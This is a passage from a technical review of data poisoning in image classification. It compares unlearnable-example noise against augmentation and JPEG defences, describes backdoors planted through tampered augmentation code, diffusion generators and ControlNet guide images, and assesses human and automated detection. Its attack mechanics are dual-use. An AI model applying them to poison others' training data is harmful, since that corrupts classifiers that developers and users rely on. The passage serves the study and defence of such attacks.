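With 60% of the images perturbed, the clean loss still falls, at 40% of its usual speed. In their CIFAR-10 tests, training on the clean 40% alone gave 88.6% accuracy, and adding the perturbed images changed little. Perturbed images can do more harm when clean ones are scarce. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 75.0% accuracy when training on only 5% of the images, all clean, and 62.7% after adding the other 95% with autoregressive perturbations.

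Someone who owns a small part of a scraped collection can therefore make their own pictures nearly useless for training but can't ruin the model.

### Tests with common augmentations

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on fully perturbed CIFAR-10 with flips and crops, then added one stronger augmentation at a time. These are the accuracies on clean test images:

| Noise | Flips and crops | With Cutout | With CutMix | With mixup |
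|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising | 16.84% | 18.86% | 21.45% | 30.52% |
| Error-minimising | 26.94% | 29.38% | 25.04% | 43.36% |
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 11.90% | 11.23% | 11.40% |

Mixup recovers 13.68 points of accuracy against error-maximising noise and none against autoregressive noise. (One of the paper's tables swaps the baselines for the first two rows, but the other two tables agree with each other.) Even with the largest gain, the network's accuracy stays below 44%, compared with about 94% when it is trained on clean images. The paper nevertheless describes strong augmentation as an effective defence against all the poisons it covers.

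Liu and colleagues compared more augmentations, again with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Every column after the first includes flips and crops, and the figures are clean test accuracies in per cent, rounded:

| Noise | None | Flips, crops | Rotation | Perspective | Greyscale | Channel shuffle | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84 | 91 | 92 | 93 | 89 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
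| Error-minimising | 21 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 89 | 58 | 23 | 29 | 48 |
| Robust error-minimising | 21 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 69 | 64 | 18 | 24 | 25 |
| TAP | 36 | 19 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 14 | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| Synthetic | 16 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 83 | 73 | 24 | 21 | 26 |
| Neural tangent | 28 | 30 | 29 | 31 | 71 | 56 | 26 | 16 | 17 |
| Class-wise filters (CUDA) | 65 | 87 | 89 | 89 | 81 | 81 | 86 | 81 | 89 |
| Self-ensemble | 28 | 9 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
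| Autoregressive | 17 | 18 | 11 | 13 | 38 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| PIL | 15 | 13 | 18 | 19 | 17 | 11 | 15 | 11 | 11 |

CUDA barely works here because the comparison limits its changes to 8/255, a limit its inventors did not impose. Against the other methods, rotation, perspective changes, Cutout and CutMix rarely help the victim much. Flips and crops sometimes help the data owner instead. They lower the victim's accuracy from 36% to 19% with TAP noise and from 28% to 9% with self-ensemble noise, which the owner makes from several checkpoints saved while training one surrogate. This may be because crops make the objects harder to learn while the noise stays easy to learn.

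Zhu and colleagues call existing methods "highly insensitive" to Cutout, CutMix and mixup. Their results fit that description, since accuracy stayed at or below 28% for all eight kinds of noise and rose by at most 8 points. But the effect of mixup on error-minimising noise differs widely between papers. Mixup raised accuracy by 3 points in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, 9 in *ARMOR*, 16 in the 2022 tests and 23 in those by Liu and colleagues. Some of these papers measure the noise differently or train for longer, and none reports how much its mixup results vary between repeated runs.

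*ARMOR* also contains the strongest evidence that poisoning is sensitive to augmentation. With error-minimising noise on photographs of 200 people's faces, mixup raised accuracy from 1.5% to 48.0%. On CIFAR-10, an automatically learned combination of augmentations called DeepAA raised accuracy from 25.1% to 56.1% with ResNet-18 and from 21.4% to 66.1% with a larger network. DeepAA can use operations that invert colours, reduce the number of colour levels or remove most of the colour. These can damage the noise in ways that mixup can't, which may explain the larger gains.

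### Removing colour and fine detail

In the nine-column table, greyscale restores accuracy on error-minimising noise from 25% to 89%, the same as for clean images in greyscale. The usual conversion replaces the red, green and blue values with a single brightness value:

$$0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$$

If the noise adds 8 to red and subtracts 4 from green, the brightness changes by only $2.39-2.35=0.04$. If it adds 8 to all three, the brightness changes by 8. The results suggest that error-minimising and synthetic noise consist mostly of colour differences, while TAP, self-ensemble and PIL noise also form patterns in brightness. Channel shuffle, which randomly reorders the three colour channels, helps against four of the five kinds of noise that greyscale weakens, but does little against autoregressive noise.

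JPEG compression describes each 8-by-8 block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of some step. If the step is 40 and the noise raises a wave's strength from 5 to 17, both values round to 0 and the noise disappears. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and fine waves usually get larger steps than coarse ones.

Liu and colleagues measured these clean test accuracies at different JPEG quality settings:

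| Noise | Quality 90 | Quality 50 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91.0% | 87.9% | 83.9% |
| Error-minimising | 25.8% | 55.1% | 80.9% |
| TAP | 20.1% | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| Self-ensemble | 12.2% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| Autoregressive | 53.5% | 86.5% | 83.4% |
| Synthetic | 26.2% | 34.7% | 79.3% |
| PIL | 35.3% | 50.9% | 76.7% |

Autoregressive noise, which resisted every mixing method, already loses much of its effect at JPEG quality 90. Its cue depends on an exact relation between neighbouring pixels. Scaling the noise preserves that relation, but JPEG breaks it by rounding the amplitudes of the waves that make up the image.

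Synthetic and PIL noise can't resist JPEG only because a linear classifier can separate their classes, which is the reason Liu and colleagues suggest. A linear classifier can also separate the classes of error-minimising noise. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) fitted one to pictures with this noise and reached 99.98% training accuracy, compared with 48% on clean pictures. Yet at JPEG quality 30, the networks of Liu and colleagues recovered to 71% accuracy on error-minimising noise but only 40% on synthetic noise. Synthetic noise consists of flat coloured patches, and JPEG preserves such coarse patterns better than fine ones.

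With compression at quality 10, the victim recovers most of the accuracy for every kind of noise in the table but loses about 8 points on clean images. Milder compression reduces clean accuracy less but helps less reliably. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports an average improvement of 38% across four methods at quality 75, with stable accuracy on clean images.

### Letting the loss choose the transformation

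A victim who doesn't know what kind of noise is in the pictures can let the network's own errors guide the choice. In a method called UEraser, the training program makes several altered copies of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss:

$$x_i^*=\arg\max_{T_k(x_i)}\ \mathcal{L}(F(T_k(x_i),\theta),\,y_i)$$

The transformations $T_k$ combine cloud-like changes in brightness or contrast, a randomly chosen standard operation, and channel shuffle. MaxUp uses the same selection rule, but the version tested earlier against targeted attacks made its copies with Cutout alone, which would leave most of this noise intact.

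As with MaxUp, the copies that have lost the cue tend to have the highest loss. Suppose a random transformation destroys the cue 40% of the time. With ordinary augmentation, the cue survives in 60% of training pictures, and the network can keep using it. With five copies of each picture, at least one has lost the cue with probability $1-0.6^5$, or 92%. The program will usually train on such a copy, so the network has to learn from the object instead.

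Zhu and colleagues tested UEraser and compression on CIFAR-10. They attribute the compression to a defence called image shortcut squeezing, and the accuracies suggest that they used JPEG at a quality of about 10:

| Noise | No added defence | Compression | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94.5% | 82.7% | 93.3% |
| Error-minimising | 24.2% | 82.8% | 91.4% |
| Neural tangent | 23.1% | 80.8% | 93.4% |
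| Autoregressive | 17.4% | 82.8% | 93.3% |
| Robust error-minimising | 22.9% | 82.6% | 69.6% |
| Their own method (MI-UE) | 10.0% | 81.4% | 67.1% |

Compression works about equally well against every method, but it reduces the victim's accuracy on clean images by 12 points. UEraser reduces it by only about 1 point and nearly restores full accuracy for three kinds of noise, but accuracy stays more than 20 points below full for the other two.

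In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) tried to replace UEraser's hand-picked transformations with learned ones. Their method, GAA, first trains a surrogate on the perturbed pictures until it relies on the cue, then freezes it. GAA then uses gradients to find combinations of up to 18 operations that raise the surrogate's loss, with penalties for altering the picture too much. It can search many more combinations than UEraser.

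Simply training on pictures altered in this way left accuracy near 25%, because many of the sampled combinations didn't remove the cue. Dang and colleagues therefore borrowed UEraser's schedule, in which the victim trains on the highest-loss copies for the first 50 epochs and on single random copies for the remaining 150. The next table compares GAA with random sampling from the same operations and with UEraser. The "before" figures come from Liu and colleagues, so they are only approximate baselines:

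| Noise | Before | Random sampling | GAA | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| Error-minimising | 25% | 77.3% | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| TAP | 19% | 77.3% | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Self-ensemble | 9% | 70.8% | 78.1% | 89.7% |
| Neural tangent | 30% | 80.3% | 55.0% | 90.2% |
| Autoregressive | 18% | 48.0% | 22.1% | 89.4% |

UEraser beats GAA on every kind of noise. GAA learned its combinations from error-minimising noise and did badly on autoregressive noise, which works differently. When Dang and colleagues repeated the search on neural tangent noise, GAA's accuracy on that noise rose to 85.9%, still below UEraser's 90.2%. They conclude that gradients find better transformations than random sampling when the search uses the right noise. But for error-minimising noise, the gain was under 3 points on ResNet-18 and there was none on ResNet-50, and they report no error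 bars. The identical GAA and random-sampling results for error-minimising and TAP noise may be a copying error.

UEraser depends on its settings too. On error-minimising noise, changing the order of its three transformations lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 69.2%.

Other defences disturb the noise without standard transformations. Adversarial training, which trains on images with small pixel changes chosen to raise the loss, gave about 85% accuracy in *Unlearnable Examples*. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) uses an image-generating model to purify the images before training and reports much better results than with Cutout, mixup, CutMix or a learned augmentation policy. Zhu and colleagues measured 84% to 91% accuracy with this purification.

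### Two meanings of "strong augmentation"

In their review, Hapuarachchi and Xiong call it "a known fact" that strong augmentation can defeat poisoning. This claim and the finding that existing methods are insensitive to Cutout, CutMix and mixup mostly concern different transformations, so they conflict less than they seem to. For availability attacks, the review relies on studies of greyscale, JPEG and similar operations, which remove the information that carries the cue. The mixing results it cites come from Borgnia and colleagues, who tested backdoors. The review later calls the reactions of poisoning attacks to augmentation "unpredictable".

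Whether a transformation separates the cue from the label explains much of that unpredictability. Mixing usually keeps them together when every picture carries noise. Greyscale separates them if the cue is in the colours, and JPEG compression does if rounding erases the cue. This distinction doesn't explain why mixup helps so much on faces, or why its effect on the same CIFAR-10 noise ranges from 3 to 23 points.

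### Noise designed to survive the defence

Data owners can also prepare for augmentation. In *ARMOR*, the owner minimises the loss on transformed copies of each perturbed picture, choosing a transformation for each class. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* makes noise more resistant to JPEG compression by crafting it with a differentiable version of JPEG. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports accuracy that is often close to random guessing under augmentation, adversarial training and purification.

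*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) argues that a combination of augmentations can restore learning even when the owner knows the combination in advance, because the owner then has to find a cue that survives many different changes. For instance, the noise has to alter brightness to survive greyscale and be coarse or strong to survive heavy JPEG compression, all within a bound of about 8/255.

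The victim also has the advantage of acting second. Owners can't change copies of their pictures that others have already downloaded, but a victim with a small set of clean test images can keep trying new transformations until accuracy improves.

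## Poison that enters through the augmentation step

The attacks described so far poison the data set before augmentation begins. Augmentation also produces training images, so an attacker who controls part of it can poison a classifier even if every stored file is clean. What the attacker can do depends on whether they control the augmentation code, a generative model that makes extra images, or only some of the images fed to that model.

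### A tampered augmentation library

Developers often download augmentation code instead of writing it. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built three augmentation routines that plant backdoors. The routines handle the training images and their labels but cannot observe the victim's model.

The simplest routine uses an ordinary transformation as the trigger. For instance, it rotates a picture by 45 degrees with some probability and changes the label to the attacker's class. The network learns to assign rotated pictures to that class, so the attacker can later rotate any picture to have it misclassified. This is the BadNets attack with a rotation in place of the patch. The false labels may expose the attack, but they are less conspicuous when the trigger is CutMix, which normally changes labels.

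Another version hides the backdoor in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic images. The GAN, called DAGAN, takes a picture and some random numbers and outputs a new picture that should belong to the same class. The attacker trains it so that, when given a handwritten 1, it sometimes outputs a 0 with a trigger pattern. The routine keeps the label "1", so the classifier learns to classify any 0 with the trigger as a 1. Rance and colleagues call this a clean-label attack because the routine never changes a label. It does not meet the definition used here, because a person would see zeros labelled as ones.

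In the last version, neither the images nor the labels look altered. AugMix normally passes a picture through several chains of simple transformations and blends the results with the original in random proportions. The attacker chooses the proportions instead. Let $B$ be a clean batch, $\hat B$ the same batch with a patch and false labels, and $A_w$ the AugMix operation with blending weights $w$. The malicious routine trains a surrogate model with parameters $\hat\theta$ alongside the victim's and looks for the weights that minimise

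$$\big\|\nabla_{\hat\theta}\mathcal{L}(\hat B,\hat\theta)-\nabla_{\hat\theta}\mathcal{L}(A_w(B),\hat\theta)\big\|$$

The victim trains on $A_w(B)$, and its parameters change roughly as they would if it had trained on the patched pictures. Gradient matching works on the same principle, but the attacker adjusts pixels once, before training starts. In the augmentation attack, the attacker can adjust only the blending weights, but can match the gradients again for every batch.

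These are some of the results:

| Backdoor | Data set | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45° | CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 94.66% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 94.37% | 100% |
| CutMix with another class | CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 94.56% | 99.48% |
| Vertical flip | CIFAR-100 | 78.13% | 74.97% | 91.94% |
| GAN, half of the 1s | MNIST digits | 99.25% | 83.30% | 99.65% |
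| GAN, a quarter of one class | Omniglot characters | 84.14% | 53.10% | 73.33% |
| AugMix, batches of 128 | CIFAR-10 | 83.83% | 79.10% | 95.77% |

The simple transformations work best and barely reduce accuracy, but some would make poor triggers in practice. A classifier with a blur backdoor would presumably assign many out-of-focus photographs to the same class, which its users might notice.

Rance and colleagues expect mixing augmentation to offer little protection here, because a later transformation doesn't undo an earlier rotation. They did not test this, but it fits the earlier reasoning about triggers that cover the whole picture, since any piece CutMix cuts from a rotated picture is also rotated.

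With the GAN backdoor, the classifier's accuracy is low enough that an ordinary test should raise suspicion. A small network normally classifies about 99% of MNIST digits correctly, and this one classified 83%. Rance and colleagues give no figures for a clean DAGAN, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the backdoor and how much from the generator's poor images.

For AugMix, the networks trained normally for ten epochs and then on ten malicious batches, or 1,280 pictures at the largest batch size. The attack's success rate rose from 84.73% with batches of 32 to 95.77% with batches of 128. Larger batches give the attacker more weights to adjust. With 20 chains, each picture has 21 weights, so a batch of 32 has 672 and a batch of 128 has 2,688. The setup favoured the attacker because the surrogate had the victim's architecture and training ended with the malicious batches. The results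 therefore don't show whether the backdoor would survive further clean training.

No single check catches all three routines. Reading the source code would reveal the changed labels in the simple attack and the optimisation loop in the malicious AugMix, which also slows training noticeably. It would not reveal a backdoor in a GAN's weights. To find that, someone has to look at the generated pictures next to their labels. This comparison doesn't help against the malicious AugMix, because the genuine routine could have produced the same output. A developer could also detect the malicious AugMix by running a trusted copy of the library with the same random seed and comparing the results, since the malicious version would blend in different proportions. *Flareon* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2022) describes another small change to augmentation code that alters neither the labels nor the training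 loss, so checking only those would miss it.

### Making new pictures from old ones

Generative augmentation creates new pixels, while flips and crops rearrange existing ones. Most recent work on generative augmentation uses diffusion models, which learn during training to remove noise added to pictures. To make a picture, a diffusion model starts with noise and removes it in steps, guided by a prompt such as "stop sign".

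A developer can generate pictures from class names alone or start from an existing photograph. In the second case, the program adds noise to the photograph and the model removes the noise. This produces a variation, perhaps a similar sign against a different background, and the variation keeps the original label.

Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of these models, works on a compressed version of the picture, called its latents. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and its latents have 4,096. According to Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, this process can erase a pixel-level trigger because compression discards fine detail, and the noise-removal steps tend to produce smooth pictures and remove what remains of the trigger along with the noise.

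The formula for adding noise to the latents $z_0$ shows why a faint trigger is easy to lose:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Suppose $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$ and the trigger changed each latent value by 0.1. In the noisy version, the change shrinks to 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. A model that has never seen the trigger will most likely fill in ordinary texture in place of the trigger.

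A model that has learned the pattern can do better, because it can combine the evidence from all 4,096 values. If we ignore the picture itself, the combined signal is $0.05\sqrt{4096}/0.87 \approx 3.7$ standard deviations, which is enough to detect reliably. So whether a trigger survives regeneration should depend partly on whether the generator was trained on it, and an attacker who supplies the generator can make sure it was.

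### A generator that adds the trigger

In an attack described by Lu and colleagues, the attacker trains a diffusion model on a set of pictures where those of one class contain a trigger, then publishes the model. When the victim uses it to generate pictures of that class, the results look normal and match their label, but many contain the trigger. The victim mixes the generated pictures with an equal number of clean real photographs and trains a classifier on them, which learns the backdoor.

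For CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues trained the generator from scratch, directly on pixels. The table compares its effect with that of poisoning real pictures in the ordinary way, at a matched poisoning rate. COMBAT uses a separate network to design a faint trigger for each picture:

| Trigger | Real pictures, 5% poisoned | Generator, whole class triggered | Real pictures, 2.5% poisoned | Generator, half the class triggered |
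|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves (SIG) | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| Turner's clean-label attack | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

When every image in the class carries the trigger, the two simpler triggers pass through the generator without loss, while the two with finer detail lose 23 to 36 points. Compression can't be the cause, because this generator does not compress images. When only half the class carries the trigger, the generator reproduces it less consistently and every attack weakens.

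The victim has little reason to suspect the poisoned images, because adding them raised clean accuracy from 93.8% to between 94.2% and 94.6%, about the same gain as from a clean generator.

Training a large generator from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which took about an hour. Plain fine-tuning with COMBAT triggers succeeded only 2.5% of the time. They attribute this to compression, smoothing and the model's difficulty learning new fine patterns, but their own tests suggest that the way the model was trained mattered at least as much. After fine-tuning only on triggered pictures of one class, the model also added the trigger to pictures of other classes, so the trigger no longer indicated the attacker's class. Their full method also trains on the other classes, pushes clean and triggered pictures apart during training, and replaces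 COMBAT's individual triggers with one smoother pattern for the whole class. It succeeded 46.5% of the time. The rate fell to 0.2% without training on the other classes, but only to 26.4% with the original COMBAT triggers.

One published model can affect many victims. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (2026) trains classifiers with a range of architectures on images generated by one infected copy of Stable Diffusion, plus 8% of the real images.

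A developer who uses someone else's generator should first check where its weights came from, for instance by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with the one the original publisher lists. This does not help if the publisher is the attacker. Defenses applied to the finished classifier may also fail. Lu and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign every image to one class, and fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. Neural Cleanse did not flag their classifiers, and no amount of pruning removed the backdoor while keeping accuracy high.

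Averaging the generator's pictures might work better against a trigger that is the same in every picture. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 60 levels, the average of 1,000 pictures has a standard deviation of about 2, so a fixed change of 10 levels should stand out against a similar average from a trusted generator. This is a rough estimate, and it would not apply to triggers that vary between pictures.

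### Tampering while the pictures are made

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that interfere with the image generator while it runs, without changing its weights. The attacker has the victim's original pictures and controls the process that makes four new pictures from each. In one class, the attacker alters enough of the new pictures to make up 20% of the class, as the paper defines that share. The attacker does not change the original pictures, the labels or the classifier's training, but knows the classifier's architecture in the main tests. A dishonest image-generation service or someone who tampered with the generation code could have this kind of access, but someone who can only upload photographs would not.

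The attacker alters the latents partway through noise removal:

$$z_t'=(1+w)\,z_t+b$$

The same $w$ and $b$ apply to every poisoned picture, and a bound limits the total change. The attacker chooses $w$ and $b$ in advance so that a surrogate classifier assigns the resulting pictures to the attacker's class. The remaining steps turn the altered latents into a natural-looking picture. Compression can't remove the trigger because the trigger enters after compression.

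Xiang and colleagues also tested six older attacks, placing their triggers on 20% of the class with and without generated pictures. With generated pictures, the average success rate fell for five of the six. COMBAT fell the most, by 14.84 points:

| Data set | COMBAT, original pictures only | COMBAT, with generated pictures | Latent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 per class | 10.8% | 8.8% | 98.3% |
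| ImageNet, ten classes | 40.9% | 14.9% | 72.4% |
| CelebA faces, 100 per class | 44.8% | 17.3% | 97.6% |
| Caltech-101 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 53.2% |
| Cars | 21.4% | 0.9% | 39.91% |
| Pets | 18.1% | 4.4% | 69.1% |
| Average | 22.70% | 7.86% | 71.74% |

Xiang and colleagues added COMBAT's triggers after generating the pictures, so regeneration can't have removed them in this test. They instead blame what they call adversarial perturbation sensitivity, the confidence a clean classifier still has in the correct class after the trigger is added. This resembles Turner and colleagues' explanation of why some clean-label poisons fail.

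The measurements only partly support this. On the ImageNet subset, the sensitivity rose from 0.33 for original pictures to 0.45 for generated ones. On Pets it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT lost about three quarters of its success there. Another possible cause is that the trigger appeared only on generated pictures during training but on real photographs in the test.

COMBAT was also weak before any pictures were generated. It reached only 10.8% on the small CIFAR-10 set, whereas Lu and colleagues measured over 90% on the full one. The small set has 100 pictures per class, so the attacker can poison only 20 without generated pictures. The drop of 14.84 points was therefore measured on an attack that already worked poorly with little data.

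The latent trigger does far better, with near-perfect success on the small CIFAR-10 and CelebA sets. Xiang and colleagues attribute the lower rate on Cars to its 196 classes. They optimised the trigger to fool an unpoisoned surrogate model, so it might also fool an unpoisoned victim with the same architecture. Yang and colleagues tested for this with their checkerboard trigger, but Xiang and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how much of the 98.3% is due to the poison.

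The trigger also survives a second round of regeneration. DataElixir, a defence that uses diffusion models to purify training pictures, lowered the trigger's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points but left it between 51% and 82%. Regenerating pictures therefore does not reliably remove a trigger that an attacker designed using the same kind of model.

A developer who buys generated pictures could ask for the random seeds and settings and regenerate a sample of them with a trusted copy of the generator. The sampling method in these experiments can produce the same picture every time from the same starting noise, so altered latents would show up as differences between the purchased and regenerated pictures. The sample would have to include every class, since the attacker alters only one.

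### Access to nothing but images

An attacker who can only place pictures in the generator's training data has the same access as an ordinary poisoner. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, tested what happens to BadNets poisons in this position. They stamped a trigger on pictures of other classes, labelled them "garbage truck" and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in the normal way on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With 10% of the training set poisoned, they asked the model for 1,000 pictures of garbage trucks:

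| Generated picture | Share |
|---|---|
| Trigger, wrong object | 54% |
| Trigger, garbage truck | 19.4% |
| No trigger, garbage truck | 26.1% |
| No trigger, wrong object | 0.5% |

The trigger appears in 73.4% of the generated pictures, an effect that Pan and colleagues call trigger amplification. If the ten classes are equally large, the poisoned pictures double the number labelled "garbage truck", so about half of the training pictures with that label already carry the trigger. The generator therefore raises the share by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than a comparison with the 10% poisoning rate suggests.

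The second row is more surprising, because no garbage truck in the training set had a trigger. The model combined the trigger from the mislabelled pictures with the real trucks to produce correctly labelled pictures of garbage trucks with the trigger, so someone checking the generated set for wrong labels would miss them.

Such pictures may do little harm to a classifier, however, since a plain patch on correctly labelled images barely creates a backdoor. This could explain why Pan and colleagues found that training a classifier on pictures generated at low poisoning rates mitigates the attack. When they poisoned only 1% of the training set, most of the extra triggers appeared on the right object, so the generator in effect corrected the attacker's false labels.

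Clean-label triggers do not depend on false labels, so they should pass through more easily. Lu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 generator with the standard procedure, so an attacker could have achieved the same results by supplying only the images. But they put the trigger on half or all of one class, a much larger share than Carlini and colleagues could have bought cheaply in a web collection. An attacker might still manage that share for a rare class.

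Attackers may need fewer pictures if the generator takes images as instructions. ControlNet is an add-on that steers a diffusion model with a guide image, such as a map of the edges in a photograph, and developers can use it to produce synthetic data with a chosen layout. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) put a small logo on some photographs, computed their edge maps, and paired those maps with one sexually explicit picture. The attacker supplies these pairs but takes no part in the training. With 1% of about 1,000 training pairs poisoned, edge maps containing the logo produced the attacker's picture 91% of the time on ImageNet with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 90% with version 2. On faces, the rate for version 2 was 98% with 1% of pairs poisoned, 74% with 5% and 92% with 10%. These irregular results suggest that training runs differ a lot, so each figure is only a rough guide.

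Lapid and Dubin measured the generated pictures but did not train a classifier on them, so their results show that an attacker can hijack the generator, but not that this harms a classifier trained on its output. An explicit picture would also be conspicuous in a set of road signs, so an attacker who wanted to poison a classifier would choose a less obvious one. Nobody has yet shown how well that works through ControlNet.

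*Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) found that GAN augmentation raised the success rate of a poisoning attack from 5.8% to 17.6% when 40% of one class was poisoned. The data were 3D point clouds, not images.

When the attacker controls only images, the most useful time to check them is before the generator trains on them. At that stage the false labels in a BadNets attack are still visible, and the developer can still trace a suspicious picture to its source. Lapid and Dubin recommend the same kind of provenance check for guide images. The developer can also check after training by sampling pictures from each prompt, because trigger amplification may make the trigger more common in them than in the original data. This works best for a visible patch, but a faint clean-label pattern could remain in every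 picture without anyone noticing.

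## Why poisoned images pass as healthy

A developer can check for poisoned data by looking at the pictures, reviewing their labels, measuring the trained classifier's accuracy, or running outlier-detection software. Inspecting stored files can't reveal poison that enters later, through augmentation code or an image generator. But most attackers can only supply pictures, and researchers have tested all four checks against this kind of attack.

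### What 8/255 looks like

Take a mid-grey pixel with a value of 128. Under a bound of 8/255, the attacker can move it to any value from 120 to 136. Screens turn pixel values into light along a curve, roughly the value raised to the power 2.2, so the change in light is larger than the change in the number:

| Bound | Possible values | Light from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 120 to 136 | 13% dimmer to 14% brighter |
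| 16/255 | 112 to 144 | 25% dimmer to 30% brighter |
| 25.5/255 | 103 to 153 | 38% dimmer to 48% brighter |

Most people could tell a large square with pixel value 136 from one with value 128 beside it. The same 8-level difference is harder to see in a poisoned photograph, because the changes usually vary from pixel to pixel and mix with the picture's texture, and the inspector has no original for comparison. Changes of this size might show up as faint grain in a clear sky and disappear in foliage.

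The bound on pixel changes is only a rough guide to visibility. Brightening every pixel by 8 levels reaches the bound, but the picture would just look like a slightly different exposure.

### Poisons that are not so clean

Some attacks visibly damage the images, although their inventors called them clean-label. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the convex polytope attack originally used a perturbation bound of 25.5/255, and they show an airplane image that the attack made extremely noisy. Feature collision had no bound. Its 30% overlay of the target is enough to add 30 levels wherever the target is 100 levels brighter than the base image.

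When every attack was then limited to changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, so it had depended on changes that a person could see. The convex polytope attack fell only from 88% to 80%, which suggests that most of its visible noise was unnecessary. The hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to 59%, although the appendix also describes its result as unchanged.

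This criticism applies less to newer attacks. Bullseye polytope and gradient matching often succeed at 8/255, and the checkerboard backdoor needs only 10/255.

### Professional inspectors

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can find poisoned images. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and used a different attack to poison 100 pictures in each set. They recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and gave each set to three of them. The annotators saw each picture with its label and had to decide whether it was clean and matched the label.

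| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisons missed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Labels and pixels | 10 | 10.8% |
| Pixels only | 5 | More than 86% |

The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. If that rate held for the sets where only pixels changed, an annotator would have flagged about 82 clean pictures and at most 14 poisoned ones. Removing every flagged picture would lower the poisoned share only from 10% to about 9.5%.

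Checking labels is much more useful, but it doesn't catch everything, and a backdoor that relies on false labels may work even if few of the mislabelled pictures get through. Turner and colleagues needed about 75, and an attacker who planted 750 could expect about 80 to get through. The annotators would still catch hundreds of stop signs labelled "speed limit", which would at least warn the developer.

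CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues did not repeat the study with larger ones. Larger pictures might make patches and overlays easier to recognise, but they also contain more texture that can hide small changes.

### Accuracy on clean pictures

A targeted attack changes the classifier's answer for one picture, which lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures by 0.01 percentage points. In Han and colleagues' undefended trials, accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 points, so even a developer who knew the expected accuracy could not notice the attack from this drop.

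A backdoor affects only pictures that contain the trigger. An ordinary test set has no such pictures, so measuring accuracy on it is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Yang and colleagues measured 94.55% accuracy for networks with the checkerboard backdoor and 94.14% for unpoisoned ones.

Accuracy falls if the poison stops the network from learning a class. When Borgnia and colleagues patched all of a class's training images instead of a tenth of them, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 85.0%, probably because the network misclassified nearly every unpatched image in that class. Reporting accuracy for each class would make this obvious, but an overall figure might not, since losing one class out of a hundred lowers it by only about one percentage point.

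The test pictures also have to come from a source the attacker couldn't alter. Suppose every ship in a scraped collection has the patch, and a developer sets aside a tenth of the collection for testing. The test ships then have the patch too, so the network classifies them correctly and accuracy looks normal. An availability attack on a whole collection should escape notice in the same way, because the held-out pictures contain the same false cues as the training pictures.

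An attacker would also find it hard to patch a whole class of scraped pictures. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results, depending on the class. Someone who controlled that source would be closer to the 10% case, where accuracy is almost no help in detecting the poisoning.

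### Filters that search for outliers

Most filters compute a feature vector for every training picture and search each class for pictures that don't fit.

Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class's feature vectors vary most. If $\mu$ is the average vector of the class and $v$ is that direction, with length 1, each picture gets the score

$$\big(\langle \phi(x_i)-\mu,\ v\rangle\big)^2$$

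and the filter removes the pictures with the highest scores. It works if the poisons create the direction of greatest variation. Suppose the clean pictures have a variance of 1 in every direction, and a share $p$ of the class consists of poisons that lie 3 units away in one direction. The variance there becomes

$$1+p(1-p)\times 3^2$$

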